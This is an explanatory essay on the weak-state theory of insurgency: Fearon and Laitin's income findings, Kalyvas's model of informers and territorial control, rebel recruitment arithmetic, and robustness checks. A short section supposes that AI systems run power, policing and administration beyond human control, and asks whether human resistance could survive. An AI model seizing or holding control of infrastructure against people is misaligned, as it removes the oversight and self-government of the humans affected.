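# Weak State Capacity as the Enabling Condition of Insurgency, and What It Implies for Resistance to AI-Run Infrastructure

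## What does the weak-state account of insurgency claim?

The weak-state account of insurgency is a theory in political science about why civil wars break out in some countries and not in others. Its most influential statement is Fearon and Laitin's *Ethnicity, Insurgency, and Civil War* (2003), which compared 161 countries from 1945 to 1999. Fearon and Laitin observe that grievances are far too common to predict where wars begin. Countries differ, they argue, in whether a small band of rebels can survive. Rebels can survive where the government is short of money, its officers and officials are inept or corrupt, and its institutions barely operate outside the towns, because such a government does not know who the rebels are or where to find them. Poor countries tend to have governments like this, so the account uses income per head as a rough measure of how weak the state is.

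The theory holds that a weak state makes an insurgency possible, but many weak states never have one. A follow-up paper, *Civil war narratives* (Fearon and Laitin 2005), examines Burkina Faso, which was extremely poor but had still had no civil war by 1999. It also had a small population, no mountains and no oil exports, all of which lower the risk in their statistical model. The country's estimated yearly risks over forty years of independence added up to about three quarters of one expected war, so peace there was no great surprise. Even the outbreak with the highest estimated probability, the South Moluccan revolt against Indonesia in 1950, was given only a 45 percent chance.

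### The terms

Fearon and Laitin define insurgency as a technique of fighting in which small, lightly armed bands wage guerrilla war from rural bases. The definition doesn't depend on the bands' goals, so it covers both communists in Southeast Asia and right-wing rebels in Nicaragua.

Civil war is a broader term than insurgency, and researchers define it by a minimum number of deaths. Fearon and Laitin count a conflict as a civil war if it is fought between a state and organised groups inside it, kills at least 1,000 people in total and an average of at least 100 a year, and kills at least 100 on each side. The last condition excludes one-sided massacres. They count the National Liberation Front's war against French rule in Algeria as a civil war inside the French empire. Nearly all the civil wars in the states that emerged from the empires took the form of insurgency, so Fearon and Laitin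 treat the question of where civil wars start as mostly a question about where insurgents can operate.

State capacity is a state's ability to carry out its decisions. Hanson and Sigman (2021), in *Leviathan's Latent Dimensions*, reduce the term's many meanings to three parts. Fiscal capacity, which they call "extractive", is the ability to raise revenue, mainly through taxes. One example is taxing income at source, which no state could do before about 1850, according to the sociologist Mann (1984) in *The autonomous power of the state*. Coercive capacity covers the soldiers, police and equipment a state can use and how well it directs them. A government that lets its soldiers loot in place of wages has little coercive capacity, even though it has an army. Administrative capacity is the ability of officials to keep records, apply rules and deliver services as instructed, as when a pension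 office pays the right people the right sum every month. In practice, the three depend on one another. A tax office, for example, needs accurate records, and it needs police or soldiers to call on when a landowner refuses to pay.

State reach is how far and how evenly government institutions operate across a territory. Pakistan's reach was uneven before 1971 because its government sat in the west and ruled what is now Bangladesh from the other side of India. The idea goes back to Mann's "infrastructural power", the capacity to get decisions carried out throughout the realm, which he separates from "despotic power", the freedom of rulers to act without negotiating with anyone. The Chinese emperor could in principle do as he liked with any subject, but only if he could reach them. Leaders of modern democracies have to bargain constantly, yet their officials can find almost anybody. Harshness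 is therefore a poor guide to reach, and the theory may count a brutal government as weak.

Legibility is how much a state knows about who lives where, what they own and what they do. The political scientist James Scott popularized the term, and in a passage reproduced in First Things' *Legibility*, he calls the premodern state "partially blind". A land register that records the size, location and owner of each field makes a countryside more legible. Low legibility can be seen in census data. Broadstreet's blog post *State capacity* describes how ages in a poor census bunch at numbers ending in zero or five, a sign that officials wrote down a guess.

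Legibility and reach reinforce each other, as colonial Mexico illustrates. According to *Fiscal legibility and state development* (2024), central rulers who could not observe local wealth tended to leave government to local elites, giving up revenue and control. Once rulers could observe more, they could monitor those elites and had reason to replace them with their own agents. Censuses and tax offices became worth investing in only after that, and they gave rulers still more information. A government that starts out knowing little about its provinces may therefore have little incentive to learn more.

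Fearon and Laitin use income per head as a proxy for state strength, which means they measure it in place of something they cannot measure directly. Some proxy may be unavoidable. In *State Capacity as Power*, Lindvall and Teorell (2016) define capacity as the effect of a state's policies on what people do, and they conclude that nobody can measure this effect directly, even in principle. Researchers can measure only the resources behind it, such as money, staff and information. But any proxy may stand for several things at once, and income per head is correlated with many things besides state strength.

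### Ethnic hatred and the end of the Cold War

Fearon and Laitin argued against a common view among journalists, policy makers and academics that civil wars had multiplied in the 1990s because the Cold War was over, and that most were rooted in ethnic and religious antagonism. Wars in Bosnia, Kosovo, Somalia and East Timor had occupied Western governments for a decade. Fearon and Laitin name Samuel Huntington, Daniel Patrick Moynihan and Michael Ignatieff among those who stressed how deep ethnic differences run. A second school, which includes Ernest Gellner and Benedict Anderson, regards ethnic nationalism as a modern product. It holds that people in a modern economy get ahead by sharing the culture of the dominant group, and that minorities who are kept from advancing turn to separatism. The two schools disagree about history, but both imply that more diverse countries should have more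 civil wars.

The number of civil wars in progress at the end of the 1990s was mostly the result of gradual accumulation since 1945, not of the end of the Cold War. Fearon and Laitin found 25 in progress in 1999, a level the world had already reached by the mid-1980s. Over the 55 years to 1999, about 2.31 wars began each year and about 1.85 ended, a small gap that left some 25 wars unfinished. The average age of the wars in progress rose from two years in 1947 to about fifteen in 1999. The Soviet collapse did add a burst of new wars in the early 1990s, and more wars began in that decade than in any other. But there were also many more countries by then, and outbreaks per country had been more frequent in the late 1940s and somewhat more frequent in the 1950s.

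They argue that among countries at similar levels of income, knowing how ethnically diverse a country is does not help predict whether it will have a civil war. In their data, the same is true of undemocratic government and of discrimination against minority languages or religions. They accept that people fight along ethnic lines, and that ethnic antagonism and grievance often motivate rebels and the people who shelter them. By their own coding, about half of the wars, excluding anticolonial ones, were ethnic and another 18 percent were mixed or ambiguous. Because this evidence concerns averages across whole countries, it cannot show whether the treatment of one particular group set off one particular war.

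The disagreement had high stakes. Fearon and Laitin conservatively estimate that the period's 127 civil wars directly killed 16.2 million people, about five times the number of battle deaths in wars between states. A government that believed the ethnic explanation might favour partition, but Fearon and Laitin warn that international support for partition would give small armed groups elsewhere more to gain from rebelling.

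### Recognised states with little control of their peripheries

The weak-state account of why wars accumulated begins with the end of the European empires. Between the 1940s and the 1970s, decolonisation produced many states with little money, weak bureaucracies and weak armed forces. All had internationally recognised governments, but many of those governments had little administrative control of their outlying regions. At independence they also lost the imperial troops that had backed up the local police.

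In support of this account, Fearon and Laitin observe that before the Second World War, five imperial states had held the same diverse, mountainous and far-flung territories with fairly little active rebellion. By 1950 the war had drained the imperial powers, and the new United Nations system favoured the movements against them, but the population had not become more diverse and oppression had not suddenly increased. This observation about the colonial record does not test the account.

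The other piece of evidence comes from France's former colonies in sub-Saharan Africa. France continued to guarantee their governments, with troops if necessary, until the late 1980s. Those 16 countries had three civil war outbreaks before 1990, while the 25 other states in the region had 17. Former French colonies elsewhere showed no such advantage, which suggests that the military guarantee, rather than French colonial administration, explains the difference. But the numbers are small, and after controlling for the other factors in the model, the difference is not statistically significant by the usual standard (p = 0.11).

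Before 2003, Robert Jackson and Carl Rosberg (1982) and Jeffrey Herbst (2000) had already described states that were sovereign on paper but barely present on the ground. *Statehood Without Capacity* (Spruk, 2026) explains why this condition might last. Foreign governments and international bodies may recognize a state on legal or moral grounds, but building capacity requires rival leaders inside it to hand over their own armed men, patronage and sources of income. Foreign aid can reduce what they lose by refusing, so that they do better for themselves by keeping the state divided. The model is theoretical, and Spruk applies it chiefly to Palestine, but it does show how weakness at independence could persist for decades without anyone wanting a weak state as such.

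### The rival reading: money and recruits

The economists Collier and Hoeffler (2004), in *Greed and grievance in civil war*, agree that opportunity explains rebellion better than grievance does, but they stress finance and cheap recruits. Rebels can draw money from natural resources, emigrants abroad or hostile foreign governments, and can recruit cheaply where young men would give up little income by joining (a low opportunity cost). Collier and Hoeffler give the example of the Russian civil war, in which desertion was ten times higher in summer than in winter because the peasants in the ranks had a harvest to bring in.

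Fearon and Laitin, like Collier and Hoeffler, expect poor countries to have more civil wars, but for different reasons. Fearon and Laitin grant that poverty helps recruitment but think income matters mainly because it indicates how strong a state's police, military and administration are. Collier and Hoeffler concede that income per head can be interpreted in more than one way.

### Onset, duration and outcome

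Onset is whether a war starts, duration is how long it lasts, and outcome is who wins or what settlement ends it. Algeria's war against France began in 1954, lasted almost eight years and ended in independence, and each of those facts needs its own explanation.

The 2003 paper deals with the onset of civil war. In the main analysis, Fearon and Laitin gave each country a 1 for a year in which a civil war began and a 0 for every other year, even if a war was still going on. Such data don't distinguish a one-month rebellion from a thirty-year one if both kill enough people, or a victory from a defeat. Fearon and Laitin say that their research "focused on civil war onset rather than termination", so they decline to judge whether redressing grievances would help to end a war already under way. Collier and Hoeffler are just as explicit about this limit, and admit that their own earlier work failed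 to separate the start of rebellions from their length.

The theory explains how the weaker side survives, but it does not establish that weak states lose to insurgents more often than strong ones do. Fearon and Laitin think that 500 to 2,000 active guerrillas can be enough for a long and destructive war. A force of that size may hold out in the hills for years without coming near the capital. Rebellions in weak states could therefore start easily and then neither win nor end, which would fit the slow accumulation of wars in their data.

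### Why ask this about AI

If AI systems ran power, communications, logistics, administration and policing, and people survived but could no longer control those systems, Fearon and Laitin's argument seems to make resistance depend on how far the systems' reach extended. Rebels begin much weaker than the government they fight, and Fearon and Laitin write that even a modest army could destroy or capture them fairly easily if it knew who they were and how to find them. Insurgents survive because the government knows too little to use its full strength against them. In 1984 Mann already thought this gap in knowledge had nearly closed in industrial countries, where the state could immediately recall masses of information about everyone and enforce its will within the day almost anywhere. By this logic, an AI controller with even greater reach would leave rebels very little room to hide, while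 one that ran the cities and neglected the hills might leave them a good deal.

Applying the theory to AI systems relies on an analogy with governments. The states in the 2003 data worked through people, who take bribes, loot villages and misreport what happens in their districts, and an AI controller might fail in other ways or in other places. The theory is also about how insurgencies start, so even from a perfect analogy we could infer only whether human resistance could begin and survive, not whether people could take the infrastructure back.

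## How does a weak state let a small armed group survive?

Insurgents begin a war with far fewer fighters and weapons than the government, so they have to hide, usually among civilians. A Pakistani officer who served in Bangladesh complained that a rebel could drop his gun in a field and pass for a farmer at work. The political scientist Kalyvas, in *A Theory of Irregular War I*, part of his 2006 book on violence in civil wars, calls this the "identification problem" and gives examples of the effort and money governments have spent because of it. By one CIA estimate, fewer than 1 percent of nearly two million small-unit operations in Vietnam from 1966 to 1968 made contact with insurgents. In 1965 Peru spent more than $10 million to defeat about a hundred poorly armed guerrillas.

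Rough terrain makes hiding easier. Fearon and Laitin expect insurgents to do better where roads are poor and the capital is far away, or where they can retreat across a border. But even rebels in the mountains need food, shelter and warnings from villagers, any of whom could then identify them to the authorities. Researchers call this denunciation, and insurgents have good reason to fear it. According to a history that Kalyvas cites, the French resistance lost more people between 1942 and 1944 to betrayal within its ranks than to German action. Communist rebels in the Philippines were so afraid of informers that they killed hundreds of their own members and supporters between 1986 and 1988.

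Fearon and Laitin argue that rebels need local knowledge to keep villagers silent, meaning information about who is doing what in each village. With it, rebels can find out who has talked, which makes their threats against informers believable. A government whose officials rarely leave the district town has no comparable knowledge. Villagers' support for the rebels' cause or shared ethnicity is a common explanation for their silence, and Fearon and Laitin accept that such sympathy helps, but they deny that rebels need it. Ethnic rebels also use local knowledge and threats to silence their own people, often with extreme cruelty.

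Silence is therefore poor evidence of what villagers want. Kalyvas quotes an American officer's account of a Vietnamese farmer who could be at a rebel rally at midnight, playing the outraged peasant, and at a government polling station the next morning. The Vietcong, the communist insurgents in South Vietnam, would claim the active support of 90 percent of his village, while the village chief would boast that more than 95 percent had voted. Fear would explain the farmer's behaviour, but so would sympathy for one side and caution towards the other, and an observer can't tell which by watching him.

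### The informer's choice

A simple condition describes when a villager will talk. Let B be the benefit of informing, such as a reward or the removal of a hated neighbour. Let ρ (the Greek letter rho) be the chance that the rebels identify the informer, and L the loss they then inflict. The villager talks if

B > ρL

As a hypothetical example, if the villager thinks the rebels' punishment is fifty times as bad as the reward is good, informing is worthwhile only when ρ is below 2 percent. If only ten people could have known where the rebels slept, and the rebels pick one at random to punish, ρ is 10 percent and the villager keeps quiet. In a town where a thousand people could have made the report, ρ is 0.1 percent and the same person informs.

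Kalyvas's formal model of denunciation has the same form. In it, an informer's denunciation gets a neighbour killed, and the neighbour's family may retaliate by denouncing the informer to the other side. Kalyvas assumes that informers want to stay alive more than they want the neighbour dead, so the decision to denounce depends on how likely retaliation is. Retaliation becomes less likely as the informer's own side gains control of the village. Where the two sides are equally strong, neither can protect its supporters, and the model predicts that nobody will denounce anyone, which Kalyvas compares to nuclear deterrence.

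An armed group needs names before it can kill selectively, so the model implies that evenly contested villages should see little selective killing. Kalyvas (2012) reports in *Micro-Level Studies of Violence in Civil War* that American military records of Vietnamese hamlets supported the model. Selective violence by the Vietcong was much more common in hamlets they mostly controlled than in contested ones. It was also more common there than in hamlets they controlled completely, where they had few opponents left to find.

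Rebels can deter informers without identifying them very accurately. The historian Peter Hart found that few of the people the Irish Republican Army (IRA) killed as informers between 1916 and 1923 had informed. A British intelligence report of 1921 reached a similar conclusion but conceded that the IRA's campaign against informers was highly effective. Neighbours who could not check the facts tended to assume that a victim must have done something. So ρ is better read as the chance of exposure that villagers perceive, and a rumour that the rebels have spies everywhere can raise it. These perceptions can also help the government. When Kalyvas asked Greek villagers why people had denounced others despite some risk of retaliation, they pointed to their neighbours' reckless driving. If people treat small risks as no risk, a government may not need to make informing perfectly safe.

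Cities favour the government because it is easier to inform anonymously there. In one Greek village that Kalyvas studied, a hooded informer came with German troops to point out members of the resistance, but so many villagers recognised him that he had to take off the hood. Fearon and Laitin found in earlier work that minority groups without a rural base were far less likely to be in violent conflict with the state, even after controlling for other differences between groups and countries. But a close-knit urban district may offer as little anonymity as a village. A woman in Northern Ireland saw her husband's killers every day and said nothing, because her father and brothers lived in the area.

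### Staying the night

A government can try to encourage people to inform by paying rewards, which raises B, or by hiding informers' identities, which lowers ρ. But a reward is little use to someone who expects to be killed for informing. Keeping police or soldiers in the village is more dependable, because the rebels then cannot easily find out who informed or come back to punish them. Occasional patrols don't achieve this. In occupied Ukraine, people who might have helped the Germans were exposed to partisan reprisals because there was no garrison nearby. During the war against the French, peasants in the Vietnamese province of Long An noticed that village councillors slept in military outposts while the communist fighters slept among the people.

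This is why a state's reach can matter more than the size of its army. A weak government may be able to send a battalion to a valley for a week, but informers still have to live there after it leaves. In early 1949, during the Greek civil war, a British military attaché reported that villagers in the Peloponnese were surly for the first few days after government troops arrived, but started to help, particularly with intelligence, once they realised the troops intended to stay.

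Kalyvas argues from cases like these that territorial control produces collaboration, largely regardless of which side people preferred before the war. When the Shining Path, a Maoist insurgency in Peru, took control of the Ene Valley in 1988, the population "joined" it. When the army began to retake the valley in 1991, the same peasants joined militias to fight the rebels. The best evidence comes from South Vietnam, where the government forcibly moved peasants into refugee camps. The removals turned many of them into Vietcong sympathisers, yet most refugees cooperated with the government, and the camps never became a security problem for it. This is hard to explain if sympathy decides whom people help.

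Kalyvas describes much of this record as anecdotal. He also accepts that causation runs both ways, because collaborators give an armed group the names it needs to tighten its control. Later researchers found exceptions. In the Colombian city of Barrancabermeja, right-wing paramilitaries killed selectively even in neighbourhoods that the guerrillas nearly controlled, and Gonzalo Vargas found that they got their information mainly from guerrilla defectors. Ravi Bhavnani and colleagues found that Israel was more likely to use selective violence in areas largely controlled by Palestinian factions. Kalyvas concludes that a side with overwhelming resources can get information without willing local informers, for example by interrogating civilians and enemy defectors. This limits the theory mostly for strong states, because a government that cannot pay for a village policeman is unlikely to run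 a good intelligence service, though surveillance technology may have made one cheaper.

### Soldiers who loot and punish

To defeat insurgents without creating more of them, government forces have to identify the active rebels and leave everyone else alone. Fearon and Laitin call this extremely difficult even for rich, well-equipped armies, citing the Americans in Vietnam, the Soviets in Afghanistan and the British in their early years in Northern Ireland. They think it is close to impossible for a poor and disorganised state. Such a state may be unable to stop its field commanders from abusing the population, or it may allow the abuse because the treasury does not have to pay soldiers who can loot.

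Indiscriminate punishment is attractive for a similar reason. According to *The Paradox of Terrorism in Civil War*, armed groups resort to it because it takes far fewer resources than selective violence, and they do so most where they lack money and information. Burning a village requires no files or informers. In Vietnam, American and South Vietnamese forces bombed and shelled most heavily the hamlets that the Vietcong fully controlled, where the government had the least hope of learning which residents were helping the Vietcong.

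Punishment of this kind removes the reason for staying out of the rebellion. A villager deciding whether to help the rebels compares the risk of helping with the risk of staying out. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the army punishes 30 percent of those who help and mistakenly punishes 5 percent of those who don't. Staying out then reduces a villager's risk by 25 percentage points. If the army begins to raid whole villages and punishes 40 percent of both groups, staying out no longer reduces the risk, even though the army has become more violent. The rebels may now offer the only protection available, and Kalyvas notes that insurgents often gain recruits after government attacks on civilians.

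The argument assumes that the rebels can offer some protection. Where they cannot, terror may work. Rex Douglass, who also studied Vietnam, argued that a credible threat of random attack could push civilians into giving information, and found that communities that gave more suffered less indiscriminate violence. This need not contradict the weak-state account. A community that could reduce the shelling by giving information had some control over its safety, which villagers lack when government soldiers live by looting them.

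Selective punishment requires competent administration as well as restraint, because people also use denunciation to settle private quarrels. In 2003 Colombian authorities arrested 74 people in the small town of Cartagena del Chairá on the word of one man, whom many residents accused of malice. Authorities can guard against false accusations by checking each one against others. In Kenya the British used several hooded informers at once, reasoning that two or three of them would recognise any real insurgent. Kalyvas found few examples of effective checking in civil wars outside areas of full control, since it requires both an efficient bureaucracy and firm control of the territory. A government that lacks administrative capacity may receive many denunciations but be unable to tell which are true.

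### Layers of agents

A central government has to rely on other people to watch the villages, and it has to watch those people too. The larger the population, the more layers of agents it needs, which is one reason Fearon and Laitin expect populous countries to have more civil wars. If each official can supervise ten others, a country with a thousand village agents needs three layers of supervisors above them, and a country with a hundred thousand needs five. If each layer passes on a report accurately nine times out of ten, the capital of the smaller country receives about 73 percent of reports intact and the capital of the larger one about 59 percent. These numbers are invented too, and they leave out officials who lie because they take bribes. A large population also contains more potential recruits, so the higher risk in populous countries does not show that supervision is the cause.

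Governments also have to choose between employing local men and outsiders. Local men know who belongs to which family and who was out last night, but they have grudges. After visiting Missouri in 1864, during the American Civil War, the Union army's inspector general recommended using troops from other states, because local soldiers were likely to use their positions to take revenge. Outsiders have fewer grudges, but they are much worse at collecting and judging information.

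A government with money may still lack local knowledge. Fearon and Laitin point out that governments that live on oil revenue have less need for tax offices that keep track of individual citizens. These governments may therefore have weaker institutions than others at the same level of income, and know less about who lives where.

### Why distance matters to rebels too

Rebel leaders also have trouble supervising their fighters, who can shirk, steal or go home, and no court will enforce a promise to fight. Gates (2002), in *Recruitment and Allegiance*, models how a rebel leader attracts followers and keeps them obedient. He finds that geography, ethnicity and ideology affect recruitment and loyalty as well as military success. Gates and Nordås (2014), in *Recruitment, Retention, and Religion in Rebel Groups*, extend the model. In it, a recruit joins only if the benefits reach some minimum,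 and stays loyal only if obeying is worth more to him than defecting and risking punishment. Leaders can more easily recruit and monitor men who are close to them.

Gates and Nordås count companionship and the sense of fighting for something among the benefits of joining an armed group, and they note that people often join groups that already contain their friends and relatives. A band that recruits near home can therefore attract members even when it has no money, although poverty may also make recruits cheaper.

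Mahmud and Vargas reach a similar result about distance in *Combatant recruitment and the outcome of war*. In their model, fighters have more incentive to shirk or desert the farther they are from their leader, because monitoring them is harder. Larger armies have more power but monitor their men less well. If this is right, a small band in its home valley has an advantage because its fighters are close to their commander, while the government's agents are far from the capital. The band would lose much of that advantage if it grew into an army and marched on the capital.

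### How many fighters can a band keep?

A little arithmetic connects recruitment to the survival of the group. Suppose that r people join each year and that a share q of the existing fighters leave through death, capture or desertion. The band stops growing when the number leaving equals the number joining, that is, when qN = r, where N is the number of fighters. It therefore settles at

N = r/q

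If a group gains 400 recruits a year, a figure chosen only for illustration, and a fifth of its fighters leave each year (q = 0.2), its size settles at 2,000. If four fifths leave (q = 0.8), it settles at 500. These totals are the two ends of Fearon and Laitin's range for a force that can keep a long war going. The example shows that a group could lose 80 percent of its members every year and remain within that range, provided that new recruits kept arriving. The match is not evidence for their claim, since other inputs would give other totals.

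In both cases the band loses 400 people a year once its size has settled. A government that counts only the rebels it has killed, captured or persuaded to desert would therefore report the same success against a force of 2,000 as against one of 500. But the two would be very different to fight, because fighters in the larger force stay for five years on average, long enough to learn the trade and the terrain, while those in the smaller one stay for about fifteen months. Starting from 100 fighters, the band with the high exit rate almost reaches its limit of 500 within three years, while the other needs about ten years to reach 1,800.

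Village police and informers raise the exit rate, q, because rebels are much easier to catch once somebody has named them. Looting and collective punishment may raise recruitment, r. If an army doubles the exit rate from 0.2 to 0.4 by raiding villages, and the raids double recruitment from 400 to 800, the band stays at 2,000 and more people have died. A weak state catches few rebels and drives more people to join them.

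The main weakness of this arithmetic is that it treats r and q as fixed. Zhukov, in a mathematical supplement to an article on civil war violence, models the numbers cooperating with each side as changing over time. Civilians in his model want security above all, and they support one side or stay neutral depending on how much danger each choice would bring. Recruitment then depends on how the war is going, so a band may grow suddenly or collapse instead of settling at a steady size. Forcing people to join also does not necessarily raise the exit rate. Gates (2017), in *Membership matters*, reports that groups which rely on coerced recruits keep their members at least as well as groups of volunteers.

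### Rebel taxes and rebel courts

Where officials are absent, others may start to do their work. Fearon and Laitin expect weak and capricious states to encourage would-be rulers who provide "a rough local justice" and claim the right to tax. These rulers need local knowledge, because a tax collector has to know who owns what and a judge has to know who is lying. In the Philippine village of Punta Dumalag, a clandestine communist organisation acted as a shadow government during the 1980s. Elsewhere in the country, villagers evidently treated the rebels as an authority too. A rebel official told a journalist that families brought him false accusations to settle personal grudges, as they also did to the army, and that his movement had its own rules on punishment.

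Such rule can be extortion, a public service or some of both. Rebels in the Philippines threatened villagers with guns if they didn't pay ten pesos. The Vietcong gave poor families a stake in their victory by redistributing land that richer peasants had abandoned. In many areas the Vietcong had been the effective government for more than twenty years, and young men there joined them as naturally as they might have joined a national army elsewhere. But the burdens grew as the war went on. The Vietcong recruited mainly by persuasion from 1957 to 1962 and later often used a draft. Even poor peasants began to wonder whether the benefits were worth it.

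Governing also makes rebels easier to find. When the Japanese army swept through central Hebei in northern China, communist organisation survived better in Yongqing than in Hejian, even though Hejian had a much stronger communist tradition. Kalyvas cites the political scientist Kathleen Hartford, who explains that the communists in Hejian had organised when the area was fairly safe, so every villager knew who the activists were and could denounce them once the party's troops had left. In Yongqing, where conditions had been dangerous from the start, part of the organisation had stayed secret.

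## How strongly does low income predict civil war?

If insurgents survive where the state is weak, and poor countries tend to have weak states, then civil wars should begin more often in poor countries. Fearon and Laitin tested this on the 161 countries that had at least half a million people in 1990. Their data run from 1945 to 1999 and contain 6,610 country-years (one country observed for one year). In that period 127 civil wars began, or 1.92 per hundred country-years. The main results leave out 13 wars against colonial empires because income figures for whole empires are very rough.

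Fearon and Laitin used a logit model, a standard method for outcomes that either happen or don't. It works with odds, which are the probability that something happens divided by the probability that it does not. A 2 percent probability, for example, means odds of 0.02/0.98, or about 0.0204. The model assumes that the natural logarithm of the odds is a weighted sum of a country's characteristics:

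ln(p / (1 − p)) = a + b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ + …

Here p is the probability that a war begins in a given year, each x is a characteristic such as income or population, and each b is a coefficient that researchers estimate from the data. If nothing else about the country changes, adding one unit to x₁ adds b₁ to the logarithm of the odds, which multiplies the odds by exp(b₁).

### What $1,000 does to the odds

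The coefficient on income per head is −0.344 for each $1,000, in 1985 US dollars. A country that is $1,000 per head poorer than an otherwise similar one therefore has 41 percent higher odds of a new civil war in any given year (exp(0.344) = 1.41). The standard error of the coefficient is 0.072, so a 95 percent confidence interval for the increase runs from about 22 to 62 percent.

The 41 percent increase applies to a yearly risk that is already small. Fearon and Laitin also give risks over ten years for a country that is at the median in everything except income. The chance of at least one civil war in a decade is 18 percent at an income of $573 (the tenth percentile), 11 percent at $1,995 (the median), and 1 percent at $9,505 (the ninetieth percentile).

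The coefficient and the middle figure are enough to calculate the other two. If the ten-year risk is 11 percent, the chance of a peaceful decade is 0.89, so the chance of a peaceful year is 0.89^(1/10) = 0.9884. That makes the yearly risk 1.16 percent and the odds 0.0117. The poorer country has $1,422 less, which multiplies the odds by exp(0.344 × 1.422) = 1.63 and raises the yearly risk to 1.88 percent. Its ten-year risk is 1 − 0.9812^10, or 17 percent. The richer country has $7,510 more, which multiplies the odds by exp(−0.344 × 7.510) = 0.076 and gives a ten-year risk of 0.9 percent. The first result is 17 percent rather than 18 because the starting figure of 11 percent is rounded.

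Of the three characteristics below, income makes the largest difference between countries near the bottom of the range and countries near the top.

| Characteristic | Ten-year risk at the tenth percentile | Ten-year risk at the ninetieth percentile |
|---|---|---|
| Income per head | 18% ($573) | 1% ($9,505) |
| Population | 6.4% (1.4 million) | 16.4% (56.3 million) |
| Mountainous terrain | 6.5% (none) | 13.2% (about half the country) |

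Income is a much better predictor of which countries will stay peaceful than of which poor countries will have a civil war. High income nearly rules out civil war, but a country with a per capita income of $573 still has an 82 percent chance of avoiding one over a decade.

Low income predicts civil war even after accounting for the difference between Western countries, which had very few civil wars, and everyone else. When Fearon and Laitin added a separate term for the West, the coefficient on income shrank only to −0.28. Among the countries of Africa, the Middle East and Asia, most of them former colonies, they estimate that $1,000 less income goes with 34 percent higher odds of civil war.

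### New states and unstable ones

Low income is only one sign of a weak state. Recent independence is another, since a new government's army is untested. Fearon and Laitin estimate that the odds of civil war are 5.25 times higher in a state's first two years than in other years. For the median country, this means an 11 percent chance of war within two years of independence, about the same as its normal risk over a decade.

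Political instability also raises the odds of civil war, by 67 percent. Fearon and Laitin call a country unstable if its score on the Polity index, which runs from −10 (most autocratic) to 10 (most democratic), moved by three points or more in any of the previous three years. Governments that mix democratic and autocratic features have 68 percent higher odds of war than full autocracies, after controlling for recent instability. Fearon and Laitin suspect that many of these governments are mixed because they are weak, and that their leaders would crush the opposition if they had the means.

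The result for new states is useful because poverty can't easily explain it. A country does not become much poorer on the day it gains independence, but it does lose the imperial army. But independence also settles who will rule, and that may give people a new reason to fight.

The result for mixed governments is less secure. Small-scale violence before a war could lead the people who compile the Polity index to score a democracy as less democratic, or an autocracy as less autocratic. Part of what looks like a cause of war could then be an effect of its early stages. The estimate also depends on how researchers treat years in which central authority collapsed altogether. If they fill in those years from the scores on either side, instead of counting them as mixed government, the effect shrinks and is just short of statistical significance.

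### Diversity, democracy and inequality

In a simple comparison, ethnically diverse countries have more civil wars, but the difference disappears once Fearon and Laitin control for income. They measure diversity as the probability that two people picked at random belong to different ethnolinguistic groups. The coefficient on this measure is 0.166, with a standard error of 0.373. The 95 percent interval for the effect of moving from a completely uniform country to a completely diverse one runs from 43 percent lower odds of civil war to about two and a half times the odds. Fearon and Laitin therefore don't find an effect of diversity, but their estimate is too imprecise to rule out a moderate one.

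Controlling for income could also hide part of the effect of diversity. The economists William Easterly and Ross Levine argued in 1997 that ethnic divisions had slowed growth in Africa. If they are right, diversity might lead to war by keeping countries poor, and a model that compares countries at the same income would miss this. Fearon and Laitin accept this possibility but reply that the violence would then probably result from poverty and weak government, as their theory holds, rather than from cultural antagonism.

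Low income even predicts wars in which fighters mobilised along ethnic lines. When Fearon and Laitin count only wars that were at least partly ethnic, in countries with a sizeable minority, $1,000 less income is associated with 46 percent higher odds of war. Ethnic diversity remains insignificant. Religious diversity is significant in this model, but they give the result little weight because a second measure of religious diversity does not confirm it.

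The coefficient on democracy is also insignificant. It is slightly positive, while the view that political grievances cause wars implies a negative one. Income inequality is far from significant too, but the inequality data were poor and covered only 108 countries, and Fearon and Laitin claim only that there seems to be no powerful relationship.

### Does the result survive other choices?

Deciding what counts as a civil war takes judgement, and Fearon and Laitin's list changed while they were working on it. Their August 2002 draft has 122 wars, and the version published in February 2003 has 127. Other researchers set a stricter threshold. In *Civil War*, a review of the economic literature, Blattman and Miguel (2010) reserve the term for conflicts with more than 1,000 battle deaths in a single year, while Fearon and Laitin require 1,000 deaths over the whole conflict.

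Fearon and Laitin repeated the analysis with three other lists of civil wars to check whether their results depended on their own list. One came from the Correlates of War project, which collects data on wars. Only 53 of its 93 civil wars began in the same year as an outbreak on their own list, yet the income coefficient was −0.309, close to the original. When they dropped the 30 conflicts that had killed fewer than 5,000 people, the coefficient grew by 21 percent. When they added the anticolonial wars, using rough income estimates for the empires, it was −0.305. The income result does not seem to depend on a particular list of wars, but Sambanis and Schulhofer-Wohl (2019) compiled a new list for 1945 to 2016 and found that several other findings in the field depend heavily on how researchers code civil war.

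Researchers also choose which of dozens of other characteristics to control for, and trying enough combinations will turn up one that makes almost any variable look important. To address this problem, *Sensitivity Analysis of Empirical Results on Civil War Onset* (Hegre and Sambanis, 2006) fixed the definition of civil war and the years covered, then tested 88 variables from the literature while systematically varying the controls. Low income and large population consistently predicted civil war onset. So did slow economic growth, recent political instability, rough terrain, inconsistent democratic institutions, and having undemocratic neighbours or neighbours at war.

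A small army was also a robust predictor of civil war, as expected if weak states enable insurgency. Ethnic difference was a robust predictor only of armed conflicts below the level of civil war. This is consistent with Fearon and Laitin's finding for large wars, but it suggests that ethnic divisions may matter more in smaller conflicts, which their data exclude.

These tests make it unlikely that the correlation between low income and civil war is an artifact of how Fearon and Laitin set up their study. But a correlation can hold whatever controls are used and still not be causal, because the real cause may be something nobody has measured.

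### Comparing a country with itself

Poor and rich countries differ in far more ways than a regression can control for. One solution is to compare each country only with itself, for example by checking whether Indonesia had more outbreaks of civil war in the years when it was poorer. Country fixed effects do this by removing the influence of anything about a country that doesn't change over time, such as its terrain or colonial past. When Fearon and Laitin added them, along with a control for the year, the income coefficient shrank to −0.24 and was no longer statistically significant (p = .16). When they used the logarithm of income instead, the coefficient was −0.78, the same as without fixed effects, and was statistically significant (p = .02).

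The two versions differ in how they treat income. If income enters in dollars, an extra $1,000 lowers the odds of civil war by the same percentage in Chad as in Switzerland. If it enters as a logarithm, equal percentage changes have equal effects, so halving any country's income multiplies its odds by 2^0.78, or 1.72. The second assumption seems more plausible, because an extra $1,000 a head could more than double the tax base of a very poor state but would make little difference to what a rich one could do. Still, both assumptions are reasonable and the result is significant under only one of them, so the evidence is weaker than the headline figure of 41 percent suggests.

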